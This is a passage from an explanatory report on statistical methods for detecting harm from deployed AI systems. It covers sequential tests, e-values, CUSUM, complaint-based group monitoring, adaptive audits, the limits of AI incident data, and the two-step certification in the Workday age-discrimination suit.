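A regulator that acts in stages can add a second threshold below the upper boundary. Suppose it takes a provisional measure when the ratio reaches 5 and confirms the measure when the ratio reaches 100. Two harmful cases among the first 30 patients are enough to reach 5. Reaching 100 takes at least five harmful cases, and five are enough only if they occur among the first 48 patients.

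We can calculate how many cases this takes on average by using logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. A harmful case adds 1.099 to the natural logarithm of the ratio, and a harmless one subtracts 0.0204. If the system is faulty, the average gain per case is 0.03 × 1.099 − 0.97 × 0.0204, or about 0.0132. The provisional measure requires a ratio of 5, whose logarithm is 1.61, and confirmation requires a ratio of 100, whose logarithm is 4.61. Dividing each logarithm by 0.0132 gives about 122 cases for the provisional measure and 350 for confirmation. Overshoot adds about 30 cases to each figure, so the gap remains about 228 cases.

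| | First threshold (ratio of 5) | Second threshold (ratio of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cases needed if the system is faulty, ignoring overshoot | 122 | 350 |
| Highest possible chance of ever reaching it if the system is sound | 20% | 1% |
| Probability of a real fault at this ratio, with a base rate of 5% | 21% | 84% |

A faulty system harms two more patients in every hundred than a sound one. Acting 228 cases earlier therefore spares about 4.6 patients, provided that the provisional measure removes all the extra harm. In exchange, the regulator accepts a risk of up to 20% of acting against a sound system at some point, since by the same argument as before, such a system reaches a ratio of 5 with probability at most 1/5. Because of overshoot, the actual risks are lower, about 14% for the first threshold and 0.7% for the second.

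The probabilities in the last row come from multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 19 by each ratio, which gives 5 to 19 and 100 to 19. At 21%, a notice, which imposes little burden, is justified, but the suspension is not, because it needs a probability of 29%. At this base rate, the suspension would need a ratio of 7.6.

After a false alarm, in which a sound system reaches a ratio of 5 by bad luck, the test takes roughly 400 more cases on average to reach a decision, usually when the ratio falls to 0.1. A regulator that finds this too long could lift the measure at a higher ratio, such as 1, but it would also release more faulty systems.

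The estimate of 4.6 patients depends on the measure stopping the extra harm while evidence about the original system continues to arrive. But if the measure requires a nurse to check every decision, and the nurse catches most of the errors, the harm rate falls to about 1%. The ratio then falls too, and the regulator might clear a system that is safe only because of the nurse. The regulator should therefore count the errors that the nurse catches, or test the system separately.

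Hospital researchers have already used two limits on one ratio. *Severe head injury in children*, a study of intensive care in England and Wales, tested whether the odds of death had doubled. It plotted the logarithm of the ratio patient by patient, with limits at 2.9 (a ratio of about 19) for error rates of 5% and 4.6 (about 99) for error rates of 1%, as Wald's formula requires. The researchers also reset the total to zero whenever it would have become negative. Resetting speeds up the detection of a decline that follows good early results, but Wald's limit on false alarms no longer applies.

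*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied a test of this type to the records of 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts. Over 83 hospital-years, the test raised six alerts about high death rates at three hospitals. The state's public reports had identified five at two hospitals. The study treated the state's classification as correct, but that classification also rested on a statistical judgment. An extra alert could therefore be a false alarm or a problem the state had missed.

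### The fastest test, under strict assumptions

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test whose two error rates are no higher than those of Wald's test needs at least as many cases on average, whether the system is sound or faulty. Such a test therefore cannot detect faulty systems faster on average than Wald's, even if it takes longer over sound ones.

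Sequential tests can need far fewer observations than tests with a fixed sample size. Ramdas and Wang give the example of a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. To keep both error rates at 5%, the best fixed-sample test needs 280 tosses and classifies the coin as biased if at least 154 are heads. In 10,000 simulations, Wald's sequential test with boundaries of 20 and 0.05 needed about 138 tosses on average for a fair coin and 139 for a biased one. The fixed-sample test can also classify the coin as biased when the evidence slightly favours a fair one, as it does with exactly 154 heads, where the likelihood ratio is 0.96. Its error rates are correct over many repetitions, but they do not measure the strength of the evidence in a particular case.

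The theorem assumes that each hypothesis specifies a single exact rate and that the cases are independent with the same chance of harm. A regulator rarely knows this much and may suspect only that the harm rate is above 1%, which covers infinitely many possible rates. *Almost optimal sequential tests of discrete composite hypotheses* (2012) reports that, for such hypotheses, statisticians have found only tests that are asymptotically optimal, meaning optimal in the limit.

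A wrong guess about the faulty rate can slow the test down. If the triage system harms 5% of patients, the ratio reaches 100 after about 130 cases on average. If it harms 2%, this takes about 2,340 cases. Below about 1.8%, the ratio tends to fall, so the regulator will probably clear the system even if it harms up to 80% more patients than is acceptable.

One remedy is to calculate separate ratios for several possible rates and average them. If the regulator averages the ratios for 2%, 3% and 5%, the result is always at least a third of each ratio. For a system that harms 2% of patients, the expected number of cases before the average reaches 100 is therefore at most about 1,460. If the rate is 3%, the expected wait is up to 433 cases instead of 350. The limits on false alarms stay the same.

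A wrong guess about a sound system's harm rate is more serious. If the hospital treats unusually sick patients and even a sound system would harm 2% of them, the ratio tends to rise, and a test without a lower boundary would eventually flag a sound system as harmful. A regulator therefore needs a credible comparison, such as the results of human triage with similar patients, before it can rely on any of the percentages in the table.

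Dependence between cases can also produce false alarms. If one network failure harms three patients on the same night, the test multiplies the ratio by 27, although a factor close to 3 might be fairer for a single event. The regulator could count such a cluster as one case, but it should adopt that rule before it sees the data.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Most researchers use p-values instead of likelihood ratios. A p-value is the probability of results at least as extreme as those observed if there is no effect, which here means no extra harm. A regulator that analyses one fixed batch of cases and acts when the p-value is below 0.05 will act against at most 5% of sound systems. This guarantee holds only if the batch size did not depend on the results.

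Suppose the regulator instead recalculates the p-value every week and acts the first time it falls below 0.05. Each check gives random variation another chance to cause a false alarm. The risk grows more slowly than it would with tests on separate data, because the weekly results share most of their data, but five equally spaced checks still raise it from 5% to about 14%. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a study with 100 checks and found false positives in 37.6% of the runs. With no limit on the number of checks, a false alarm becomes certain in most standard settings. Statisticians call this kind of repeated checking "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

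Medical statisticians have known of the problem for decades. According to *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson explained it to doctors that year in a two-page note in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with a simple table of corrected thresholds. Regulators who watch a live database are especially exposed to the problem, because they can check as often as they like and may not record the checks that found nothing.

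### E-values and Ville's inequality

An e-value is a number that is never negative and that averages at most 1 when there is no extra harm. Large e-values are evidence of harm. The running ratio in the triage example qualifies. If the system is sound, the average factor by which a new case multiplies the ratio is

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97 / 0.99) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1.

The ratio behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on harm at fair odds. If the system is sound, the gambler gains nothing on average, however long the game lasts. In that case, Ville's inequality (1939) limits the chance of ever reaching $100 to at most 1 in 100, and the chance of ever reaching $5 to at most 1 in 5. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (van Meer and Koning, 2025) gives the example of doubling one's money, which has at most a 50% chance of ever happening in a series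 of fair bets.

Suppose the gambler stops on reaching $100 and does so with probability *q*. The average final wealth is at least 100*q* dollars, because wealth is never negative. Fair bets cannot raise the average above the starting $1, so *q* is at most 1%. This limit covers the whole game, so it still holds if the regulator checks the ratio after every case. The cases need not be independent, as long as a sound system's chance of causing harm in the next case, given everything so far, never exceeds 1%.

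Investigators can also multiply e-values from successive investigations. If patient records give an e-value of 5 and a later technical test gives 20, the combined e-value is 100. This works even if the regulator decided to run the technical test because of what it saw in the records. Ordinary p-values are hard to combine in that case, because the regulator would not have run the later test if the earlier results had been less worrying. Ramdas and Wang require investigators to fix the method before the new data arrive and to include every result, even one that weakens the case. They imagine countries pooling vaccine trials, with richer ones starting a programme at an e-value of 20 and poorer ones waiting for 100. Several authorities with different thresholds could share evidence about an AI system in the same way.

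E-values have a particular advantage when a regulator has more than two options, as in a staged scheme, where it can do nothing, act provisionally or act finally. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 5 if the measure is provisional and 100 if it is final, and the regulator wants the average loss to be no more than 1 for each system that is sound. With p-values, it might act provisionally below 1/5 and finally below 1/100. Either rule alone would meet the target. If the regulator used both, it would act provisionally against 19% of sound systems and finally against 1%, for an average loss of 1.95. Ramdas and Wang prove that the average stays within 1 if the regulator uses a single e-value, acting provisionally when it reaches 5 and finally when it reaches 100. They also prove that every rule that meets such a target amounts to using an e-value.

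This holds when the regulator chooses once, at a time that may depend on the data. If it imposes the provisional measure the first time the ratio reaches 5, its losses also include those from alarms that later fade, and the limit goes back up to 1.95. The regulator can reduce those losses by lifting the measure promptly when the evidence weakens.

This flexibility lowers statistical power, the chance of detecting a real harm with a given amount of data. In the coin example, a tester who looked only once, after 280 tosses, and required an e-value of 20 would need 162 heads instead of 154. The chance of detecting the biased coin would fall from 95% to about 79%. Checking after every toss recovers the lost power. Wald's test with the same upper boundary detected the coin in 96% of simulations, although some runs took more than 280 tosses. Van Meer and Koning also found a slight loss of power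 at the planned end of a study, but their tests could stop earlier or continue past that point.

Much of the loss of power comes from the test being stricter than the regulator required. The e-value procedure that Patra and Jha simulated gave false positives in only 2.2% of runs, although its limit was 5%. Brannath and Fischer (2026) show in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that e-value tests are formally equivalent to the adaptive designs that drug companies use, in which researchers may change a trial partway through. Adaptive designs are meant to use the whole permitted error rate, whereas e-value tests often leave some of it unused so that the study can continue later. If a regulator knows that it will review the evidence only once, on a fixed date, an ordinary test is better. For open-ended monitoring, where nobody knows how many checks there will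 be, the loss of power is usually worth accepting.

### Why drug trials demand stronger evidence early

The stopping rules in drug trials seem to conflict with a low first threshold. In a group-sequential trial, a committee examines the results at a few planned points and can stop the trial if the drug clearly works. One of the most common rules, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, requires far stronger evidence to stop at the first analysis than at the last.

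The rule uses a z-score, the number of standard errors between the observed result and no effect. A single test at the usual 5% level requires a z-score of 1.96. The O'Brien–Fleming values for five looks at the data are shown below. The likelihood ratios compare two hypotheses, that the effect is the size the trial was designed to find and that there is no effect. They assume a trial large enough that a single final test would have 90% power.

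| Look | Share of the data | z-score needed | Equivalent p-value | Approximate likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 260 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 91 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.008 | 32 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 | 11 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 | 4 |

At the first look, the drug's measured effect must be five times as large as the effect required at the last look. A first threshold set at a likelihood ratio of 5 would require a z-score of only about 1.8 at that first look.

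The trial's rule is strict because stopping is close to final. After the committee stops a trial for success, patients in the comparison group may switch to the drug, and researchers lose the chance to learn about its long-term benefits and rarer side effects. Early results also come from few patients and vary widely. Finally, the early looks use so little of the permitted 5% that the last threshold stays close to 1.96, so the committee can check the trial along the way with almost no loss of power.

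A provisional measure does not have these consequences if the regulator can reverse it and evidence continues to arrive. The regulator in the triage example can order nurses to check the system's decisions when the ratio reaches 5 and still apply the threshold of 100 to the permanent measure. The chance of a mistaken permanent measure is still at most 1%. The early check temporarily burdens up to 20% of sound systems, a separate risk that the regulator can weigh against the protection it gives patients. Trial committees could similarly order closer monitoring of patients on a weak sign of danger but require strong evidence before they stop the trial.

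The argument does not cover a suspension that ends the supply of data or ruins the company before the review. Such a suspension has much the same effect as stopping a trial, so it should require similarly strong evidence.

Drug trials do give a good reason not to make a final decision on early data, even when the likelihood ratio is high. The results that cross a boundary early are mostly those that chance has exaggerated. For the triage system to reach a ratio of 100 within 48 patients, at least five must have come to harm, a rate of more than 10%. If the true rate is 3%, the regulator would be right that the system is faulty, but it would estimate nine or more extra harms per hundred patients when the real number is two. It might then ban a system that needed only a nurse's check.

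Wald's test alone does not prevent this, since its boundary is the same after 48 cases as after 480. In the trial above, a ratio of 100 corresponds to a z-score of about 3.9 at the first of the five looks, which is more lenient than the O'Brien–Fleming value, and about 3.0 at the last, which is stricter. A regulator could combine the two approaches by acting provisionally as soon as the ratio reaches 5 and making the measure permanent only after both a ratio of 100 and a minimum number of cases. The provisional measure protects patients during the extra wait if the harm is real.

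## Detecting harm from reports about AI systems in use

Wald's test assumes that a system is either sound or faulty from the first case to the last, but an AI system can change while in use. The developer may update the model, the hospital may start to admit sicker patients, or users may use the system for a new purpose. A regulator watching the triage system would then have to detect a rise in the harm rate from 1% to 3% without knowing when it might happen.

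The longer a system has been sound, the longer the running likelihood ratio would take to reveal a new fault. The ratio tends to fall while the system is sound, and after 1,000 cases it would typically be near 1 in 10,000. If the system then became faulty, the regulator would need about 700 more cases just to bring the ratio back to 1.

### Watching for a change

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a solution, the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM. The regulator keeps a running total of the logarithm of the ratio, as in Wald's test, but resets it to zero whenever it would become negative. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a boundary. The researchers who monitored intensive care in England and Wales used the same reset. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that the reset amounts to treating every past case as a possible start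 of the fault and using the one that fits the data best.

If a regulator watches a system continuously, even a sound one will eventually set off an alarm. The regulator therefore can't limit the chance of ever having a false alarm, and instead controls the average number of cases between false alarms. In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (1971), Lorden considered all rules that keep this average above a chosen number γ, and looked for the one that detects a change with the shortest average delay in the worst case. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, the paper gave the first result of its kind, showing that CUSUM comes close to the best possible delay as false alarms become rarer. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) recounts that Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal for independent cases, and that Lai extended Lorden's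 result to some kinds of dependent data in 1998.

For large γ, the average delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(γ) / *D*,

where *D* is the average amount that each case from a faulty system adds to the logarithm of the ratio. In the triage example *D* is 0.0132. Since γ appears only inside a logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds a fixed 2.303/0.0132, or about 175 cases, to the delay. During those 175 cases, a faulty system harms 3.5 more patients than a sound one would.

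The formula estimates such differences reliably, but its estimate of the delay itself can be far off unless false alarms are extremely rare. A direct calculation for the triage example gives the figures below. The delays are for the worst case, in which the running total was at zero when the fault began.

| Ratio that triggers an alarm | Average cases between false alarms | Average delay after a fault begins |
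|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 475 | about 90 cases |
| 100 | about 16,000 | about 305 cases |
| 1,000 | about 160,000 | about 480 cases |

If the hospital sees 100 patients a day, a boundary of 5 produces a false alarm about every five days, a boundary of 100 about every five months, and a boundary of 1,000 about every four years. The longest of the three detection delays is still under five days. A ratio of 5 was a reasonable first threshold for a single test, but under continuous monitoring it suits only a measure the hospital could tolerate every week, such as a second look at recent decisions.

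Xie and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with simulated data whose average shifts after 500 observations, by too little to see in a plot. With a boundary of 2 on the logarithmic scale, CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations after it occurred. A boundary of 1 would have detected it sooner but raised a false alarm at observation 112.

### Using complaints alone

CUSUM requires a record of every case, including the harmless ones, but a regulator often has only complaints from people who believe a system harmed them. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such complaints to identify groups that file more than their share. If women under 25 make up 5% of a lender's applicants but 12% of the people who complain, the lender may be treating them worse than other applicants.

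The database operator first lists the groups, which can overlap, and finds each group's share of the system's users. It then chooses a factor β and tests whether any group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of users. In one version of the method, every report updates an e-value for each group. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and β is 1.5, so the limit is 15% of reports. With the largest bet the method allows, a report from the group multiplies the group's e-value by 1.85, and a report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.85. These factors would average 1 if exactly 15% of the reports came from the group. The method adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive.

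Testing many groups at once creates more chances for a false alarm, so the operator raises the threshold. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on false alarms overall, it flags a group only when the group's e-value reaches 290. This delays detection only modestly, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold. Dai and colleagues also tried two simpler versions, which count each group's reports and compare the count with a limit that allows for repeated checks. One has an exact guarantee, while the other is usually faster but has only an approximate guarantee when there are few reports.

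A group may complain more often without suffering more harm, so an operator who infers harm from complaints needs an assumption about who reports. If no group files more than *b* times as many reports per harm as the average, then a group whose share of reports is β times its share of users suffers harm at a rate at least β/*b* times the average. For example, if β is 1.75 and *b* is 1.25, the group suffers at least 40% more harm than average. But if *b* could be as high as 1.75, the same reports would be consistent with no extra harm, and the operator cannot work out *b* from the reports.

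Another approach separates true reports from mistaken ones. Suppose that unharmed members of a group report at the average rate for the whole population, and that harmed members report at twice that rate. If the group's share of reports is 1.5 times its share of users, the system must have harmed half of the group. The basic method also assumes that reports are independent and come from an unchanging mix of people, although Dai and colleagues say that other models could replace these assumptions. The method is designed to find unequal harm, so it would not detect a fault that harmed every group equally.

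### Tests on vaccine and mortgage data

Dai and colleagues first applied the method to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and replayed the reports in the order they arrived in 2021. With β at 2, the e-value version flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Raising β to 3 delayed these dates only to 5 April and 15 May. The approximate counting test flagged the men sooner, on 22 February, after 34 reports.

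Later research confirmed that young men had the highest risk, and Dai and colleagues suggest that such a test might have identified the problem with less data than researchers used. But the demonstration had the advantage that the researchers already knew which disease to look for, though an operator might have learned this from early case reports. Myocarditis is also more common in young men regardless of vaccination, so they would probably have been over-represented in the reports even if the vaccine were harmless. The test found the group that reported most, and other studies had to establish the cause. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence* also warns that methods that perform well on established drug reactions may do worse on new ones, because doctors and patients report the two differently.

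The second test used 2019 mortgage data from three large US lenders. An applicant was counted as harmed if they were refused a loan despite having low debts relative to income. No database of complaints existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated three patterns of reporting among rejected applicants. In the first, 90% of those with healthy finances complained, but only 10% of those in the worst financial position did. In the second, every rejected applicant complained. The third reversed the first, so people with weaker finances complained more. The table shows the average number of reports the e-value version needed before it flagged any of 115 groups.

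| β | Healthy finances, more complaints | Every rejected applicant complains | Weak finances, more complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

Alarms therefore came sooner when reporting was worse. The groups that the e-value version flagged had suffered the harm at 1.65 to 1.98 times the average rate, so in hindsight its alarms were sound. The approximate test did less well. When β was 1.6 and applicants with weak finances filed more complaints, it raised an alarm after only 271 reports, and on average the group it flagged had suffered 5% more harm than the population as a whole.

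An operator that saw only the complaints could not have been sure that the alarms were justified. When every rejected applicant complained, one group filed 2.3 times as many reports per harm as the average. With that difference, even a β of 1.8 does not guarantee that an alarm is justified, because 1.8/2.3 is less than 1.

Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it over time, and the statistical guarantee holds even when the same data are reused. This suits a two-threshold scheme. When a group passes 1.2, after several hundred reports, a regulator could demand the lender's records and check whether it rejected comparable applicants at different rates. Waiting for a β of 1.8 would take thousands more complaints and still leave doubt about whether some groups are more likely to report than others.

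### Audits that adapt as they go

Once complaints suggest a weakness, an auditor can test the AI system directly. Experts often have to grade each answer, so auditors tend to use only 10 to 50 test cases and choose new ones based on earlier results. Ordinary statistical tests are not valid under these conditions. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) instead uses e-values, which remain valid however the auditor picks the cases.

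Their procedure tests two opposing claims. The developer claims that the system performs adequately in every sizeable subgroup of cases (at least 5% of the total in the experiments). The auditor claims that the search will find a subgroup where performance is inadequate within a fixed number of test cases. The system has a weakness if the evidence refutes the developer's claim, and passes this audit if it refutes the auditor's. The auditor stops when the e-value against either claim reaches 20, which limits the chance of a wrong rejection to 5%.

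An auditor can detect a severe weakness quickly. Suppose the required accuracy is 83% and the auditor bets that accuracy on one type of question is 58%. Each wrong answer multiplies the e-value by 0.42/0.17, or about 2.5, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.58/0.83, or about 0.7. If the auditor is right, the e-value reaches 20 after about 17 answers on average, ignoring any overshoot past 20. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, an auditor who knew where the weakness lay needed 15 to 25 answers.

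Passing a system takes longer than failing it. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reliably declare a pass before the auditor has used up the budget, because the auditor might still find a weakness. A pass also proves little if the search was poor. In the simulations, systems with a real weakness often passed audits that followed a fixed sampling plan. A pass shows that the system is sound throughout only if the auditor's method would eventually find any weakness that exists, and then only in the limit of a large budget.

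They also audited a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems and drug use, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. An automated auditor that did not know the categories learned to concentrate on those with low agreement. Because an auditor may need several attempts to find a weak spot, the most powerful version of the test spread its bets over many possible starting points, an idea from change detection. Human auditors may search differently, and Zhou and colleagues leave studying them to future work.

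An adaptive audit is a good way to decide whether to keep a provisional measure, because its evidence doesn't depend on who complained. But the auditor needs access to the system and a reliable way to grade its answers. And finding poor accuracy in a subgroup doesn't show how many people the errors harmed.

### Alarms in 135 of 135 runs

The limits on false alarms hold only if the data meet certain conditions. When they don't, alarms can far exceed those limits, as Han and Qu (2026) show in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*. They studied software that corrects the forecasts of general-purpose AI models as the true values arrive. A statistical monitor, which works much like a running e-value, raises an alarm when the data seem to have changed enough that the software should adapt faster. They ran every combination of five real data streams (including weather, electricity and traffic),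 three forecasting models, three versions of the software and three random seeds. The monitor's guarantee, where it applies, would allow an alarm in about 7 of the 135 runs on average. The monitor raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms in each run.

The guarantee requires the forecast errors to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of the same errors is equally probable. Real forecast errors come in runs, with large ones following large ones. The set-up made this worse, because each forecast covered 96 time steps and shared 95 of them with the next. The software also learned from its errors, so each correction affected the errors that the monitor received next.

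Some of the alarms may have reflected real changes, since nobody knows whether the five streams were stable, so Han and Qu also tested the monitor on artificial data. When they fed it exchangeable scores, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs, which suggests that its basic construction did not cause the alarms. When they ran the whole system on data that contained no change, it raised an alarm in all 60 runs. A version with a different detector, CUSUM, also raised alarms in all 135 original runs, even with a boundary of 100,000.

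The software responded to alarms by reacting more strongly to new data and discarding much of what it had learned about its own uncertainty. Without this response, false alarms would have done little damage. During a bad spell in the weather stream, the monitor raised an alarm every five to ten steps, so the response never had time to fade. With one forecasting model, the squared error at the worst step was about 12 times as large as without the monitor. With the other two, the corrections went out of control in all six runs. Discarding the uncertainty information alone reproduced these failures, but the stronger reaction alone never caused one.

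The most useful part of the software was a simple rule that limits the influence of any single extreme error. The rule does not depend on a guarantee about false alarms. When Han and Qu corrupted 5% of the values in one stream with isolated spikes, forecast error rose by 332% without protection and by 15% with the rule.

Han and Qu examined a single design for forecasting software, so the failure rate does not carry over to regulation, but the feedback between alarms and data could. If a regulator responds to an alarm with a public warning, the publicity may bring in more complaints, which trigger another alarm and a stronger warning. NHTSA saw complaints about phantom braking rise around press coverage. A regulator can test for this weakness by running its monitor on products it has good reason to think are safe and counting the alarms. It should also choose a first response that does limited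 harm even if false alarms keep renewing it.

### What AI incident data lack

Most public records of AI incidents fall far short of these conditions. The AI Incident Database, one of the largest, collects mainly news reports. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared its entries on autonomous vehicles with official records from California, where companies testing such vehicles must report every collision within ten days. From 2019 to early 2025, the database recorded at most 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and it remained statistically insignificant after allowing for a reporting lag of up to six months.

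Abraham and colleagues also used each source to sort the months into phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Part of the mismatch is to be expected because journalists cover serious or unusual crashes, while the state also counts minor ones. The comparison shows that news reports are a poor substitute for a count of collisions, though they might still be a fair guide to the most serious accidents.

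Reports also arrive late and unevenly. The average delay for the autonomous vehicle incidents was 170 days, far longer than the few days that a better statistical test could save. Coverage depends on what interests journalists, so reports may increase because journalists are paying more attention.

Even complete reports would not show the rate of harm without a measure of exposure, or how much people use a system in situations where it could harm them. California also collects the miles that test vehicles drive. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database hardly changed, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, although the decline was small enough to be due to chance. No such measure exists for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings made with AI. Abraham and colleagues had to estimate exposure from the popularity of eight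 free software projects, which is a poor indicator of how many people use them for fraud.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much exposure can matter. It estimates how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when users in the United States sought support. The number of these harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations in which users sought this support tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to 33%. A regulator that looked only at the number of harmful conversations would conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous, even though the average conversation had become safer. More people still received a harmful response than before, which may be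 reason enough to act.

These estimates are fragile. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures for its own products to every chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers. Nearly all the estimated improvement comes from OpenAI's own tests of newer models in difficult conversations, so the regulator would be relying on the developer for its evidence of safety. Allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per conversation fell, a 10% probability that both were rising, and a 32% probability that the data were inconclusive.

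The chatbot figures also do not establish cause, because a bad response may not have changed what the user did. A reporting system could record the product and version and keep the conversation, while protecting the user's privacy. Investigators could then at least rule out cases in which the AI system played no part.

Finally, many entries are not independent. The OECD's AI incident monitor contained 8 matches for the chatbot question in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025. In the AI Incident Database, general articles instead made the count too low. Two matches in 2024 represented two harms, but 12 matches in 2025 represented between 10,000 and 110,000, mostly because two entries each described large numbers of people. A sequential test that treated each entry as one independent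 case would be badly wrong in either database.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should interpret the reports instead of leaving the decision to a formula. By reading the reports, they identified when Waymo began testing in California, when its competitor Cruise expanded there and when Cruise withdrew. These events changed people's exposure to autonomous vehicles, but the researchers acknowledge that the events don't show whether the danger per mile changed. Experts can make better use of poor data, but they can't calculate a rate of harm without knowing how much a system is used. Legal duties to report incidents would help only if they also covered the extent of use.

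### How many safety signals prove real

Vaccine surveillance, which has much better data than reports about AI systems, gives an idea of how many signals turn out to be false. The Vaccine Safety Datalink covers 9.2 million people a year in eight US health care organisations, and its records include people who had no adverse event. Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) describe three years of its work in *Active surveillance for adverse events*. Researchers used sequential tests to monitor five vaccines for five to seven possible harms each. Of the ten signals that appeared, one led to a change in national vaccination policy, and investigators found the other nine to be spurious.

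Chance was only one of the causes. Others were unsuitable comparison groups, imprecise estimates of the normal disease rate, and doctors changing how they recorded diagnoses or entering the wrong codes. Yih and colleagues corrected some of these problems but expected others to recur in any such system. A stricter boundary would not have solved them, so investigators had to read patients' charts and repeat the analysis with better controls.

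The proportion was very different for drug reports to the FDA. In *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), Dhodapkar and colleagues examined signals from these reports that the agency had made public between 2008 and 2019. HealthDay (2022) reports that they found 603 signals, that the FDA had resolved 68.5% of them by December 2021, and that 78% of the resolved signals led to regulatory action. The FDA published these signals itself, whereas the vaccine system counted every crossing of a statistical boundary. Regulatory action also requires less evidence than scientific confirmation, since an agency may add a warning to a label while the cause is still uncertain.

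Individual reports can nevertheless reveal harms that statistical comparisons miss. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*, which presents the vaccine industry's perspective, reviewed the earliest COVID-19 vaccine signals that the EMA's safety committee identified in 2021. All of them came from traditional surveillance, mainly reports of individual patients, rather than from comparing the number of events with the number expected. A few well-documented cases should therefore be enough to meet a first threshold for AI harms, even when nobody can yet calculate a rate.

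Ten vaccine signals are too few to establish how often signals in general turn out to be real, and the rate for AI reports may be higher or lower. If one signal in ten were real, the cost rule would support the notice from the earlier example, but the suspension would have to wait until investigators had checked the data behind the signal.

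## Two-step certification in United States courts and the Workday case

US federal courts have used notice to potential members of collective actions as a provisional measure for almost forty years. The decision to send notice and the stricter later review both concern whether the members' claims are similar enough for one court to hear together. Neither step determines whether an employer underpaid or discriminated against anyone.

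### How a collective action works

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 guarantees a minimum wage and overtime pay. It allows employees to sue for themselves and for others who are "similarly situated", a phrase it does not define. Congress later extended the procedure to the Equal Pay Act and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which protects people aged 40 and over. A worker joins such a suit, called a collective action, only by filing written consent, whereas the judgment in a class action usually binds every member who has not opted out. Congress added the consent requirement in 1947 because people with no personal stake had brought too many suits, as the appeals judge Willett (2021) recounts in *Swales v. KLLM Transport Services*.

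Under the consent rule, the legal deadline for each worker's claim keeps running until that worker's consent reaches the court, so workers need to learn of the lawsuit in time to join. In Hoffmann-La Roche v. Sperling (1989), the Supreme Court confirmed that trial judges may help notify potential members, but it did not say how similar those people must appear to be before a judge does so.

Most judges adopted a two-step procedure from a 1987 New Jersey case, Lusardi v. Xerox. The first step is preliminary, or conditional, certification. The judge reads the complaint and perhaps a few sworn statements, and decides whether the plaintiffs have made substantial allegations that a single decision, policy or plan affected the whole group. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has called this test "loosely akin to a plausibility standard". If the plaintiffs meet it,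 potential members receive a court-approved notice. This is the only formal consequence, and the employer does not have to pay anything or change its practices.

The stricter review usually comes after discovery, when each side must give the other documents and testimony. The employer can then ask the judge to decertify the group. Many courts consider how much the members' jobs differ, whether the employer has separate defences against them, and whether one trial would be fair and practical. The Ninth Circuit has criticised this approach for letting judges break up groups just because they are awkward to manage. That court instead asks whether the members share a question of law or fact that would help to resolve their claims. If they do not, the judge dismisses the people who opted in, and the original plaintiffs continue alone.

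A judge's decision to keep a collective together or break it up does not settle whether the employer discriminated against any of its members. Preliminary certification is therefore weak evidence of harm, although news reports can make it sound like a finding against the company.

### The allegations against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in February 2023, according to HR Dive, alleging that its AI discriminated by race, age and disability. Only the age claim became a collective action. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes the evidence. Mobley said he had applied without success for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's screening. Four other people over 40 swore that they had each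 submitted hundreds of applications through Workday and received almost nothing but rejections. Each described at least one automated rejection for a job whose requirements they met.

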